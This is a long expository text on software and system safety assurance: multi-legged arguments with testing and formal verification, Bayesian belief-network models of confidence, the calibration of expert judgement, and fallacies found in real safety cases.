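Engineers often add evidence as a second argument leg instead. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging routines that a fault might activate. Testing leaves 5% doubt about this claim, and static analysis, which examines the program without running it, leaves 10%.

If either leg alone could support the claim, the claim loses its support only when both fail. The doubt is therefore at most 5%, the better leg's chance of failing. If the legs are independent, the doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%.

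Most of the benefit therefore depends on the legs being independent. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that they are, and assumes that otherwise they always fail together. The doubt is then 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.95%, and more than half of it comes from the 10% chance that the legs are not independent.

Standards recommended such arguments before anyone had a theory of them. A British defence standard from 1997 suggested one leg based on proof and another on testing, and the safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station also used two legs. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) made what they called a tentative start on a theory in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, having first presented it in 2003.

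They divide the weaknesses of a leg into weak evidence and doubtful assumptions. Let a be the doubt that the evidence leaves even if the assumptions are true, and p the chance that the assumptions are false. If the assessor cautiously treats the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, the doubt is at most

a(1 − p) + p

For the shutdown computer, 4,603 tests without a failure leave a doubt *a* of 1%. If the engineers also have 1% doubt about whether the simulated demands are realistic, the total doubt is about 2%. Ten times as many tests would make *a* practically zero, but the total would still be 1%. More testing on the same simulator can't reduce it below that, which is a good reason to spend the money on a second leg.

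How much the second leg helps depends on r, the chance that both sets of assumptions are false. For two testing legs, the doubt is at most a(1 − r) + r. For a testing leg and a proof, which leaves no doubt if its assumptions are true, it is at most a(p − r) + r. With a and p both set to 10%, a testing leg alone leaves 19% doubt and a proof alone leaves 10%. Together they give:

| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Doubt from two testing legs | Doubt from testing and proof |
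|---|---|---|
| 10% (always false together) | 19% | 10% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| 1% (independent) | 10.9% | 1.9% |
| 0% (never false together) | 10% | 1% |

The first row shows no benefit over the better single leg. With two testing legs, the doubt never falls below 10% because Bloomfield and Littlewood gave no credit for having two valid tests instead of one. If two valid tests made the claim certain, the doubt in the independent case would fall from 10.9% to 2.8%, but they thought this assumption might be unrealistically optimistic.

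### Why legs are rarely independent

Engineers who discover that their simulated demands were unrealistic also learn that they understood the plant less well than they thought. They should therefore worry more about the specification, even though a different leg of the argument depends on it. Bloomfield and Littlewood borrowed this reasoning from research on programs written by separate teams to the same requirements, where claims that the versions fail independently are rarely believable.

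They also cite a study of physics, a field in which rival groups routinely check each other's work. For more than a century, physicists overestimated the accuracy of their measurements of constants such as the speed of light.

The proof shows that the program matches the specification, and the people who build the test oracle often work from the same document. If the specification leaves out a requirement, a program that doesn't meet that requirement can pass the proof, and the oracle may mark its responses as correct.

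Engineers can try to choose legs whose weaknesses don't coincide. For example, they could build the oracle from a physical model of the reactor without looking at the specification. Bloomfield and Littlewood thought this approach might work better for arguments than for programs, because people may know more about how arguments go wrong. But they expected that each leg would have to rely on weaker assumptions and would need more evidence to reach the same confidence.

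### How a belief network works

The formulas for two legs treat r as a fixed number, but the evidence from one leg can change how much an assessor trusts the assumptions of the other. A Bayesian belief network can represent this effect.

Each node in the network stands for something uncertain and has a table giving the probabilities of its possible states. An arrow from one node to another means that the second node's probabilities depend on the first node's state. When someone observes the state of one node, Bayes' theorem gives updated probabilities for all the others, including those upstream.

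The smallest useful network has two nodes, with an arrow from "specification correct?" to "program passes verification?". Suppose the engineers are 99% sure that the specification is correct. A program has a 10% chance of passing verification against a correct specification, because few programs are free of faults. Against a wrong one, suppose it always passes. The joint chances are:

- correct specification and a pass: 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099
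- wrong specification and a pass: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

If the program passes, the chance that the specification is wrong rises from 1% to 0.01 / (0.099 + 0.01), or about 9%. This good news about the program therefore makes the engineers more suspicious of the specification it follows.

The arrows left out of a network also represent beliefs. If two nodes have no arrow between them, learning about one may still change the assessor's belief about the other, but only through other nodes. An expert who approves the diagram accepts all these independence assumptions, so somebody should explain them to the expert first.

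### A model of testing and verification

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a network of six nodes for a system like the shutdown computer:

- whether the specification is correct
- whether the test oracle is correct, which depends on the specification
- the system's true pfd, which also depends on the specification
- whether the system passes verification, which depends on the specification and the pfd
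- whether the tests are free of failures, which depends on the oracle and the pfd
- whether the regulator accepts the claim that the pfd is below 10⁻³, which depends on the results of testing and verification

They considered only the ideal result, in which the system passes verification and every test. Twelve numbers then represent an expert's beliefs. Three describe how likely the specification and the oracle are to be correct, separately and together. Two give the chance that the system is perfect, with a pfd of zero, one if the specification is correct and one if it is wrong. Four set the shape of the two curves for the pfd if the system isn't perfect. The last three are the number of tests n, the chance α that a perfect system fails verification, and the chance ξ that an imperfect one passes it.

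The chances of good results are then:

| Result | If the pfd is zero | If the pfd is s, above zero |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in n tests, correct oracle | 1 | (1 − s)ⁿ |
| No failures in n tests, faulty oracle | 1 | 1 |
| Passes verification, correct specification | 1 − α | ξ |
| Passes verification, wrong specification | 1 | 1 |

The second and fourth rows express the assumptions that a faulty oracle never reports a failure and that any system passes verification against a wrong specification. Littlewood and Wright tentatively called these assumptions conservative. They also required a wrong specification to make a high pfd more likely, and assumed that the simulated demands were perfectly realistic.

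Littlewood and Wright derived a formula for the doubt, which let them see why their belief network gave a particular answer. Most people who use belief networks instead type numbers into a program and read off the answer.

### How much a second leg can help

In the paper's favourable case, testing or verification alone leaves a doubt of 0.12. Together they leave 0.045, a reduction of almost two thirds. Multiplying the two doubts would give 0.014, about a third of the correct figure.

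Even this result depends on the unusual belief that the oracle is more likely to be faulty if the specification is correct (62%, in the figures that Littlewood and Wright list) than if it is wrong (29%). They describe the association between a faulty oracle and a wrong specification as positive, but in these figures it is negative. With a positive association of the same size, their formula gives about 0.09 for both legs together, so the second leg removes only about a quarter of the doubt.

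In another of their examples, errors in the specification and the oracle are positively associated. The expert is 80% sure that each is correct, and there is a 10% chance that both are wrong, against 4% if they were independent. Verification alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, testing alone leaves 0.074, and both together leave 0.062. Adding complete formal verification to testing therefore removes about a sixth of the remaining doubt, and verification can be expensive. Bloomfield and Littlewood mention a safety-critical system for a Paris railway, with about 20,000 lines of code, whose safety assurance took 100 person-years.

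### When good results lower confidence

A long series of tests without failures can raise doubts about the test oracle. In an example from Littlewood and Wright, the expert expects a pfd of about four in 10,000, which would produce about seven failures in 17,921 tests, but the tests show none. Either the system is better than expected or the oracle is missing failures. The probability that the oracle is faulty rises from 0.6% to 47%, and confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³ falls from 99.6% to 66.8%.

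Their most striking example involves two legs that each increase confidence on their own:

| Evidence | Confidence in a pfd below 10⁻³ | Chance that the specification is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8001 | 0.034% |
| Verification only | 0.9659 | 3.9% |
| 10,006 failure-free tests only | 0.999627 | 0.042% |
| Both | 0.9671 | 3.7% |

Adding a successful verification to the successful tests increases the doubt from 0.04% to 3.3%, almost ninety times.

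At the start, the expert is nearly certain that the specification is correct but has 20% doubt about the claim, because the system may still be bad. If the specification is correct, passing verification almost rules out a bad system. But a pass also raises the chance that the specification is wrong from about one in 2,900 to one in 26. In this example, a system always passes against a wrong specification but has less than a 1% chance of passing against a correct one, because so few systems are perfect.

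The tests alone also practically rule out a bad system, unless the oracle is faulty, and they hardly affect the expert's trust in the specification. After the tests, verification can rule out almost nothing more, so its main effect is to make the expert more suspicious of the specification.

The failure-free tests can't remove that suspicion, because in this example a wrong specification nearly always comes with a faulty oracle, which passes every test. When both are wrong, the system has an 88% chance of a pfd above 10⁻³. The chance that both are wrong is 3.7%, and multiplying the two percentages gives the whole 3.3% of doubt.

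When either of two legs could support the claim on its own, the doubt was supposed to be no greater than that of the better leg, which is 0.04% here. That bound holds only if the assessor judges each leg using all the evidence. The 0.04% for testing dates from before the verification, which has since undermined the oracle the tests depend on.

The comparison with backup systems also fails here, because a second argument leg brings new information that can lower an assessor's trust in the first leg. By contrast, if engineers add a second shutdown system to a reactor, and either can stop the reaction alone, the pair is at least as reliable as the better one.

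### How realistic the reversal is

Littlewood and Wright doubted some of the numbers in their own example. The expert is almost completely certain of the specification, and the curves for the pfd assign a lot of probability to systems that fail on nearly every demand. They took no position on whether real experts hold beliefs that would produce the reversal. They also acknowledged that their supposedly conservative assumptions might have caused some of the strange results.

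Assuming that a system always passes verification against a wrong specification has a strange consequence, because a failed verification then proves that the specification is correct. In the example with 10,006 clean tests, a failed verification would therefore raise confidence above 99.999%.

This problem can arise in other cases too. An assessor's confidence before a check is always the average of her confidence after a pass and after a failure, weighted by the chance of each. If a pass would lower her confidence, a failure would have to raise it. A regulator can therefore test her own beliefs by asking whether she would feel safer if the system had failed. For a very long test, she might reasonably say yes, because a few failures would show that the oracle works, but it is harder to see why a failed verification would make her feel safer.

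A weaker version of the assumption is more plausible, because a specification that leaves out the difficult requirements may be easier to satisfy than a complete one. If only one system in ten would pass against a wrong specification, the doubt after both legs in the same example would be about 0.34%, still nine times the doubt from testing alone. The reversal disappears only when a pass is about as likely with a wrong specification as with a correct one.

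The reversal can also occur without extreme numbers. If the oracle is faulty exactly when the specification is wrong, the formula gives the expert who is 80% sure of each 8.8% doubt from testing alone and 10.4% from both legs. Adding verification starts to increase doubt when the oracle has about a 70% chance of being faulty with a wrong specification and about an 8% chance with a correct one. Such strong associations seem quite possible where engineers build the oracle from the specification and copy its mistakes, though Littlewood and Wright wondered whether they were implausible.

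In these milder cases the loss is small, and it still depends on assuming that everything passes against a wrong specification. The model therefore shows that good results do not always help, but it gives little reason to think that large reversals are common.

The harm may also occur in only one direction. Littlewood and Wright searched for a case in which clean tests lowered confidence after a successful verification, but found none and conjectured that none exists in their model. They did find cases where the tests barely raised confidence. In one, 19,921 clean tests raised it from 0.59 to 0.71 without other evidence, but only from 0.67018 to 0.67025 after verification.

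They hadn't expected any of these results when they designed the network, even though it had only six nodes and they had greatly simplified it. They took this as a warning against trusting the output of larger networks that nobody has analysed in the same way. This supports Strigini's view that formal arguments can introduce problems of their own. But the formal analysis also let them find and explain the effect, which they would probably have missed in an informal argument.

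### Parallel legs without a stronger claim

Strigini recommended spreading the evidence over separate legs, but accepted that the legs together might not support a stronger claim than each does alone. The company gains confidence in the claim it already makes.

The bound from Bishop and colleagues shows roughly how much a second leg can help. In the earlier example, the simple argument for a pfd of one in a million left an expected pfd of at most 1.99 per million. If a second leg cuts the doubt from 1% to 0.5%, the bound falls to 1.50 per million, and if it cuts the doubt to 0.1%, the bound falls to 1.10. A good second leg can therefore provide most of the benefit of a claim a thousand times stronger.

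Separate legs are also easier to check. A regulator can follow the statistics without understanding the proof, and if she finds that the simulator was unrealistic, she still has a complete argument from verification. In a merged argument, she would have to work out which conclusions depended on the simulator.

But writing the legs separately doesn't make them independent, and it can hide what they share. The specification matters to both testing and verification, but a reader who considers one leg at a time may never notice this. Littlewood and Wright found no standard way to combine separate models of two legs into one model of both. Someone has to work out the connections between the models, which is difficult.

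A regulator can reduce this problem by asking for a list of the assumptions that the legs share, and by refusing to multiply the doubts about each leg as if the legs were independent. She can also ask for a direct check of the specification, where testing and verification are most likely to fail together. If a test fails, she knows that the verification leg's claim that the program has no faults is false, and that she has only the testing leg left.

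## Experiments on expert judgement

All the calculations so far start from numbers that somebody has to supply. An assessor might say she is 90% confident that a car meets its engineering goal, or 80% sure that a test oracle is correct. If no data support such a number, the result depends on how good her judgement is. Psychologists and risk analysts have been testing such judgements since at least the 1970s.

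### Judging what is missing

Engineers often analyse a hazard with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice missing branches. Their full tree for a car that won't start had seven main branches, such as a weak battery, a faulty ignition system and vandalism, and the last was "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car not starting and divided them among the branches. A second group did the same with a tree that lacked three branches.

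Leaving a cause off a diagram doesn't make it less common, so the second group should have assigned all the cases from the missing branches to "all other problems". If the first group had given 40 cases to those three branches and 5 to "all other problems", the second group should have given 45 to "all other problems". But both mechanics and students were insensitive to what was missing.

Expertise seems to help somewhat. In a later experiment, reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still didn't adjust completely. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations: unlisted causes may be hard to recall, the categories may be ambiguous, or people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The last would be especially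 worrying for assurance cases, because the regulator receives a professional document from a company that knows the system better than she does.

An expert who approves a fault tree as complete is making the same kind of judgement as the mechanics did. Strigini expected experts to be fairly reliable at finding types of error they have met before, because people are good at recognising cues. An omission may provide no cue, so an engineer's judgement that a tree is complete could deserve much less trust than her judgement that one part of it is wrong.

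### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

A European project that ran from 1998 to 2001 came closer to real safety work. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, describe how seven professional teams separately analysed the risks of one plant, which stored ammonia for a fertiliser factory. The teams came from organisations such as Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the Dutch research institute TNO. They all had the same documents and could visit the site, and the plant's staff answered their questions.

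The teams agreed on eleven accidents that everyone would assess, and six of them estimated how often each accident would happen. Some of their estimates were very far apart:

| Accident | Lowest estimate (per year) | Highest estimate (per year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 |
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 |
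| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 1,400 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 |
| Pressurised storage tank ruptures | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 26 |

The estimates for the truck's unloading arm range from one accident in 270 years to one in 6.7 million years. Nobody knows the true frequency, but one or both of those estimates must be wrong by a factor of at least 157, the square root of the ratio between them, because a true value closer to one estimate is further from the other.

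The teams disagreed partly because they read the question differently. For the main feed pipe, one team considered 10 metres of pipe and another considered 1,000. In the project's final comparison, the ratio for the 10-inch pipe fell from 20,000 to 6, probably because the teams had agreed on more of their assumptions by then. But the ratio for the truck's unloading arm was still 14,000. The teams had assumed similar numbers of deliveries, but they considered different causes of failure and took their failure rates from different databases. For the storage tanks, some teams used the same database but picked different numbers from it.

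Most of these teams used fault trees or event trees, which are formal arguments in that anyone can check the arithmetic. The teams used judgement to choose what to put in them. Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that the analyst's judgement significantly affects the results of risk studies, and asked analysts to report their assumptions clearly so that the authorities can evaluate them.

The six teams agreed much better on which accidents were more likely. All six rated the rupture of a truck's tank least likely, and four put the ship's unloading arm among the most likely. The seventh team counted how many independent things would have to go wrong instead of estimating frequencies. Its count put the truck's tank among the most likely to fail and the ship's unloading arm among the least. So the six teams may have agreed partly because they shared a method. Still, an analyst's judgement may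 be good enough to decide which hazard to deal with first, even if the analyst's numbers are too unreliable to support a claim.

### Overconfidence

Inaccurate estimates would do less harm if experts knew how inaccurate they were. A person is well calibrated if the statements she makes with 90% confidence are true 90% of the time. Strigini's survey of the psychology, first written in 1994, reports that people tend to be overconfident and that researchers have seen this in predictions of failure rates.

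In a 1976 experiment, expert engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would collapse. Their predictions formed two clusters, and the embankment collapsed at a height between them, outside the 95% confidence limits of both. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier European exercise on system reliability with a similar result, in which each team's own error range was significantly narrower than the spread of the teams' estimates. A regulator who saw only one team's report would therefore have underestimated the uncertainty.

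The largest collection of data comes from a method for scoring experts that Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s. Organisers ask each expert questions from the expert's own field. The expert doesn't know the answers, but the organisers can find them out. For each question, the expert gives a best guess and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time.

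If a well-calibrated expert gives 90% ranges for ten questions, about one range should miss the true value. Such an expert would miss seven or more only about once in 110,000 tests, so an expert who does that almost certainly gives ranges that are too narrow. Cooke's measure of statistical accuracy is a probability of this kind, calculated from slightly more detailed answers. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, looked at 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

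Experts also differed greatly in accuracy. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that in a typical study the best expert's statistical accuracy was 890,000 times the worst expert's. Cooke wrote in the magazine *Resources* that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status, which are roughly the evidence given in a safety case that describes someone as a recognised expert.

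Strigini found less evidence about software, but it supports the same conclusion. In one experiment, software engineers believed they found more bugs by testing a program than by inspecting it, but the experimental log showed the opposite. He also cites the "preposterous" safety estimate for the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose unsound design killed several patients.

### More evidence and longer arguments

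Some of the research in Strigini's survey helps explain why extra evidence could make a case more convincing but no more accurate. People often judge how likely something is by how well its description fits a familiar type, and a lot of irrelevant detail can be enough to make them do this. They also trust a set of facts more when the facts agree, even if those facts were bound to agree. A regulator who reads a company's process audit, staff training records and compliance certificate may feel that three sources support the shutdown computer, when all three mainly show that the company is well organised. In many studies, physicians' judgements didn't improve with more information or experience.

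A similar error can make longer arguments seem more convincing than they should. People tend to overestimate the chance that several statements are all true, because they start from the chance of one and don't lower it enough for the others. In the earlier example, fifty independent subclaims with 1% doubt each leave only a 60.5% chance that all are true. A reader who starts at 99% and adjusts too little might end up 90% sure. The reader's overall estimate would then be least accurate for the longest arguments, where accuracy matters most.

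This is a plausible psychological mechanism for Strigini's second proposition, that complexity makes a case less trustworthy. But the evidence is indirect, because most subjects in these experiments were lay people answering short questions. The mechanism also suggests an easy defence, which is to do the multiplication on paper.

### When experts do well

Some experts, such as weather forecasters, are routinely good at judging probabilities. Forecasters can compare their predictions with the actual weather every day, so those who say "70% chance of rain" too often soon find out. Experts on rare failures get almost no such feedback, as in the earlier example of twenty products without an accident.

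Experts can get much better feedback on smaller questions. An engineer who judges whether simulated demands look realistic can compare them with recordings from the plant, and someone who estimates how many faults a review will find gets an answer within weeks. Experts can earn trust in their judgement on such questions, which supports Strigini's view that an assurance case should move judgement towards easier questions.

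Judgement also depends on how a question is asked. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many apparent failures of judgement came from stating problems as probabilities, when people are naturally better at counting. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a test detects 9 of them but also gives a false alarm for 50 of the 990 healthy people. It's fairly easy to see that only 9 of the 59 people who test positive are ill. When researchers gave the same kind of information as percentages, people often ignored how rare the disease was and got the answer badly wrong.

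Combining evidence about a specification and a verification result is the same kind of problem, so an assessor could use counts for it too. But nobody has the experience to judge a claim of one failure in a billion hours, even when it is reworded as a count. People also tend to remember vivid events, so their counts can be wrong even for events they have seen.

### How a weak opinion hardens

An inaccurate judgement does less damage if people correct it as soon as better evidence arrives. But people often adjust an initial figure too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Experiments have found that people revise probabilities by less than Bayes' theorem requires. Suppose a senior engineer is 95% sure that a system meets its target, and then a test gives a result that is 19 times as likely if the system misses the target as if it meets it. His confidence should fall to 50%, but if he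 has anchored on his first opinion, he might still say 80%.

People may also explain away results that contradict their beliefs. In his survey, Strigini describes how someone who believes that a design method causes a certain defect can treat each contrary case as a special exception. There is some evidence that putting such exceptions into words strengthens people's belief in their theory. An assurance team that writes a justification for every awkward test result could have the same problem.

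The wording of a question can affect which number an expert anchors on. An engineer asked for the failure rate he is 95% sure the system won't exceed tends to start from his best guess and not move far enough. If he is asked how likely the rate is to exceed 10⁻³, his answers usually imply a wider range of uncertainty, although the two questions are equivalent in theory. A regulator can take this into account when she words her questions to a company's experts. She can also ask an independent assessor for an estimate before showing him the company's figure.

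An opinion can also gain authority as it passes from one person to another. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described this in his work on the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The people who produced the accuracy figures knew the figures' weaknesses and were fairly uncertain about them. People who used the figures, or managed programmes that depended on them, were more certain. People further from the source, such as supporters of rival weapons, were uncertain again. MacKenzie called the dip in uncertainty among users the "uncertainty trough".

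Strigini suggested in 2004 that weakly supported opinions could deepen the trough in assurance. The ammonia plant shows how this might happen. An analyst who picks a failure rate from a database knows that a colleague might have picked a different one. The planner who decides how close to the plant people can live may see only a line on a map, and would be right to trust that line less than its appearance suggests.

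Neither MacKenzie's work on missiles nor Strigini's paper measured the effect in assurance cases. A study could do so fairly easily by separately asking a case's authors and the managers who rely on it how likely the main claim is to be true.

### Scoring the experts

Companies can respond to these problems by asking for judgement more carefully and giving more weight to people who have shown they judge well. In Cooke's method, each expert's weight depends on their statistical accuracy and on how narrow their ranges are. Both are necessary, because a forecaster could be perfectly calibrated just by announcing the average chance of rain every day. The method usually ignores experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff and weights the others' probabilities in proportion to their scores.

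Combining experts' probabilities can give a different estimate from averaging their best guesses. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their best guesses was 533, but the median of their combined probabilities was close to 200, whether or not the organisers weighted the experts by performance.

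Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, made the same comparison across 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 questions. They report that performance weighting improved on averaging best guesses by 65%, and that combining probabilities with equal weights improved on it by 46%. These percentages mean that the errors from averaging best guesses were typically 1.65 and 1.46 times as large as those from the two methods, which therefore reduced the error by about 39% and 32%. Most of the gain came from asking experts how uncertain they were and combining their probabilities, rather than from weighting experts by performance.

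The comparison also seems to use the same questions to set the weights and to measure the errors, which favours performance weighting. A fairer test uses about 80% of a study's questions to set the weights and the rest to score the results. On that test, performance weighting scored better than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. The score rewards both statistical accuracy and narrow ranges.

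Performance weighting did better than equal weights because its ranges were narrower. Its average statistical accuracy was slightly lower, at 0.43 against 0.54. A perfectly calibrated assessor would average 0.5, so both scores are good. Most individual experts do far worse. But a regulator who worries mainly about overconfidence could reasonably choose equal weights, which are simpler and don't need test questions.

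Cooke invented the method, and earlier tests by other researchers gave mixed results. Colson and Cooke's 2017 review says that one researcher found that performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Two other researchers found a significant advantage in a set of 28 studies but none in a set of 40. Colson and Cooke reply that these tests removed one question at a time, which they consider biased against performance weighting.

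There is stronger evidence that some experts are better than others. Cooke and colleagues tested whether luck could explain the differences in experts' scores by randomly shuffling the answers among the members of each panel. They rejected that explanation at significance levels between one in a million and one in a trillion.

Asking more people isn't a complete solution either. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' best guesses vary widely and that their errors appear to have very fat tails, so a few guesses are wrong by a huge amount. His simulations show that averages of such guesses may never converge, however many people contribute.

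For rare failures, the main difficulty is finding suitable test questions. Organisers can ask about the failure rates of older equipment or the number of faults found in past projects, but they can't ask about systems that have demonstrated a pfd of 10⁻⁹. They can only assume that someone who does well on the first kind of question would also do well on the second. Cooke's studies have the same problem in other fields, because people ask experts about quantities that are hard to observe.

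The improvement is also small compared with the disagreement at the ammonia plant. The comparison is rough because the studies measured error differently, but reducing an error by 39% wouldn't help much with an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 157. Still, a company that relies on one senior engineer could benefit a good deal from asking several people for ranges and reporting how much the ranges differ. In the embankment experiment, a range that covered both clusters would have contained the right answer.

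### From the laboratory to the assessor's desk

A sceptical engineer could object that, unlike a psychology student guessing the answers to puzzles, she has weeks to work, colleagues to correct her and a file of evidence to consult. Strigini accepted much of this. He noted that few experiments had observed practitioners first-hand, that the professions studied varied widely, and that some apparent errors arose because subjects misunderstood the question.

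Experts at work also face pressures that most experiments leave out. Admitting uncertainty can damage an expert's reputation. An engineer who knows that her opinion will decide whether a dangerous system goes into service may find it hard to accept a risk that is neither eliminated nor negligible. Strigini thought people in this position might sort hazards into those that must be eliminated and those that are negligible, and then believe that the design had already dealt with all of the first group. A laboratory experiment with nothing at stake could therefore overstate how well experts judge at work.

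The ammonia project had realistic tasks but no true answers to compare the estimates with, and the experiments that had true answers mostly did not test estimates of rare failures. A study could combine these strengths by having assessors also predict more frequent events at the same plant. If the seven teams had estimated how often small leaks would occur, a few years of maintenance records could have shown whose estimates were closest.

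## Errors in real arguments and what formal logic can catch

Experts who disagree about failure rates can also disagree about whether an argument is any good. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for fallacies, or faulty steps of reasoning, in real safety cases. They found eight that anyone could read and chose three that people could follow without specialist knowledge:

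- a plan by Eurocontrol, an air traffic organisation, to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them
- a proposed store for radioactive waste in a layer of Swiss clay, which the case claims will stay stable enough for at least ten million years
- a preliminary study for a single safety case covering all of Eurocontrol's airspace

Two of the researchers read each case separately and noted the faults they saw. They then compared notes and agreed on a list of 45:

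| Kind of fault | What goes wrong | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reasons | The premises don't bear on the claim | 16 |
| Faulty use of language | The wording is ambiguous or misleading | 10 |
| Omission of key evidence | The argument leaves out something it needs | 5 |
| Red herring | An irrelevant point distracts the reader | 5 |
| Hasty generalisation | Too few examples support a general claim | 4 |
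| Wrong conclusion | The evidence supports some other claim | 3 |
| Composition | The whole supposedly has a property because each part does | 2 |

The Eurocontrol plan claimed to have enough evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of the four supporting premises stated only that somebody had specified parts of the training. The airspace study argued that the whole airspace would be safe because each region would be. It left out what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft to a controller in the next.

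### How far the reviewers disagreed

The two reviewers found similar numbers of faults, but mostly different ones. The last column follows from the other counts:

| Safety case | Pages read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Agreed list | Found by both, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying closer together | 9 | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Waste store | 22 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole airspace | 2 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

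Some of this disagreement is less serious than it looks, because 15 of the 16 "wrong reasons" were the same inference, repeated in the first case. Reviewer A marked it a few times and then stopped, while B marked every instance. But in the same case, each reviewer found two examples of ambiguous language, and neither of A's matched either of B's. A, who knew more about logic, found a greater variety of faults.

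Counting the repeated inference once, the reviewers found 31 different faults. A found 24 and B found 12. B found 5 of the 24 faults that A found, or about a fifth. If B also found about a fifth of all the faults in the three cases, there were about 58, and both reviewers missed about 27. This rough estimate would be too low if the same faults were easy for both reviewers to find, and too high if the reviewers disagreed about what counts as a fault.

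The longest text had the fewest faults, which doesn't fit Strigini's view that complexity makes a case less trustworthy. But three cases are too few to settle this. The two airspace cases were also preliminary, and the reviewers read only their diagrams, which fit many steps of argument on a page.

Length could still make faults harder to find. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, mention that an air traffic control safety case can be more than 500 pages long and refer to nearly 400 other documents. They also cite the safety researcher Tim Kelly's warning that reviewers who have to extract an argument from a large document may mainly check its presentation.

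### Formal and informal fallacies

Formal logic can reliably catch only some kinds of fault. A formal fallacy is a mistake in the form of an argument, which remains visible if meaningless symbols replace all the words. Consider this argument:

1. If the shutdown computer is safe, it will pass its tests.
2. It passed its tests.
3. Therefore it is safe.

Logicians call an argument of the form "if P then Q; Q; therefore P" affirming the consequent. It is a mistake: if an animal is a dog, it has four legs, but a cat's having four legs doesn't make it a dog. A computer can detect this mistake without any information about the argument's subject.

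An informal fallacy depends on what the words mean or on facts about the world. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon gives the example of a woman who concludes that there is no car in her garage because she looked inside and saw none. A company might similarly conclude that its system has no other hazards because nobody has found any. Both arguments have the same form, but the first is good because it's hard to overlook a car in a garage. To judge the second, a reviewer has to know how thoroughly the company searched.

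Most safety arguments contain a step like the company's. Their authors identify hazards by some reasonable method, deal with each one, and conclude that they have dealt with every hazard. In this inductive step, true premises make the conclusion likely, whereas in a deductive step they would guarantee it. An author can make the step deductive by adding the premise that the list of hazards is complete, but Graydon points out that this only moves the uncertainty into the new premise.

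### Twenty proposals and the Desert Bank

Many researchers have nevertheless proposed writing assurance arguments in formal logic. In 2015 Graydon searched four digital libraries for such proposals and selected 20 papers. Eleven suggested putting all or part of an argument's content into symbolic logic, and six claimed or implied that machine checking would justify more confidence in the conclusion. None of the 20 gave substantial evidence of a benefit.

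Only one of the papers tried to show that there was a problem for a machine to solve. It cited the audit by Greenwell and colleagues. Graydon examined the seven kinds of fault in that audit and found that none was strictly formal. A proof checker, a program that tests whether each step follows by rule, can't detect an omission because it has no information about which evidence matters. It also can't detect the composition fault unless someone specifies that neighbouring regions affect each other.

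Graydon illustrates the limits of such checking with a fictional company called Desert Bank. Three premises go into Prolog, a programming language based on logic:

1. Desert Bank is a bank.
2. Banks are next to rivers.
3. If a thing is of a certain kind, and that kind is next to something, then the thing is next to it too.

Prolog validly derives that Desert Bank is next to a river. The conclusion is false because "bank" means a company in the first premise and the edge of a river in the second, and Prolog treats both as the same symbol. Using two different symbols would break the proof, but the author would first have to notice that the word had two meanings.

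This kind of mistake can occur in real software. An engineer might measure how long a task takes when nothing interrupts it and record the result as a premise. If another part of the argument applies that figure to a task that other tasks interrupt, the program may miss its deadline even if every step of the argument is valid.

Graydon's analysis has a weakness too, because it relies on only three safety cases. Even if 63% of all safety cases contained a formal fallacy, there would be a 5% chance of picking three without one. The two reviewers had each missed many informal faults, so they could also have missed formal ones. Graydon found no evidence on how well people spot formal fallacies. Greenwell and colleagues later listed 33 fallacies for safety engineers, but left out formal ones because they assumed that a machine could check purely deductive arguments.

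### What formal arguments cost

Few people can read a formal argument. Software engineers learn symbolic logic at university, but many managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors do not. Some of them need the safety case for years after approval, for example to find out how the designers assumed people would use the system. Graydon warns that a formal argument could make a system less safe if it causes more misunderstandings than the checking prevents.

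Some people dislike even ordinary diagrams. In the interviews by Diemert and colleagues, 17 of the 19 practitioners had used structured notation, and many said it helped them organise information. But four made negative comments, and one complained that details of the notation distracted people from the argument's premises and reasoning.

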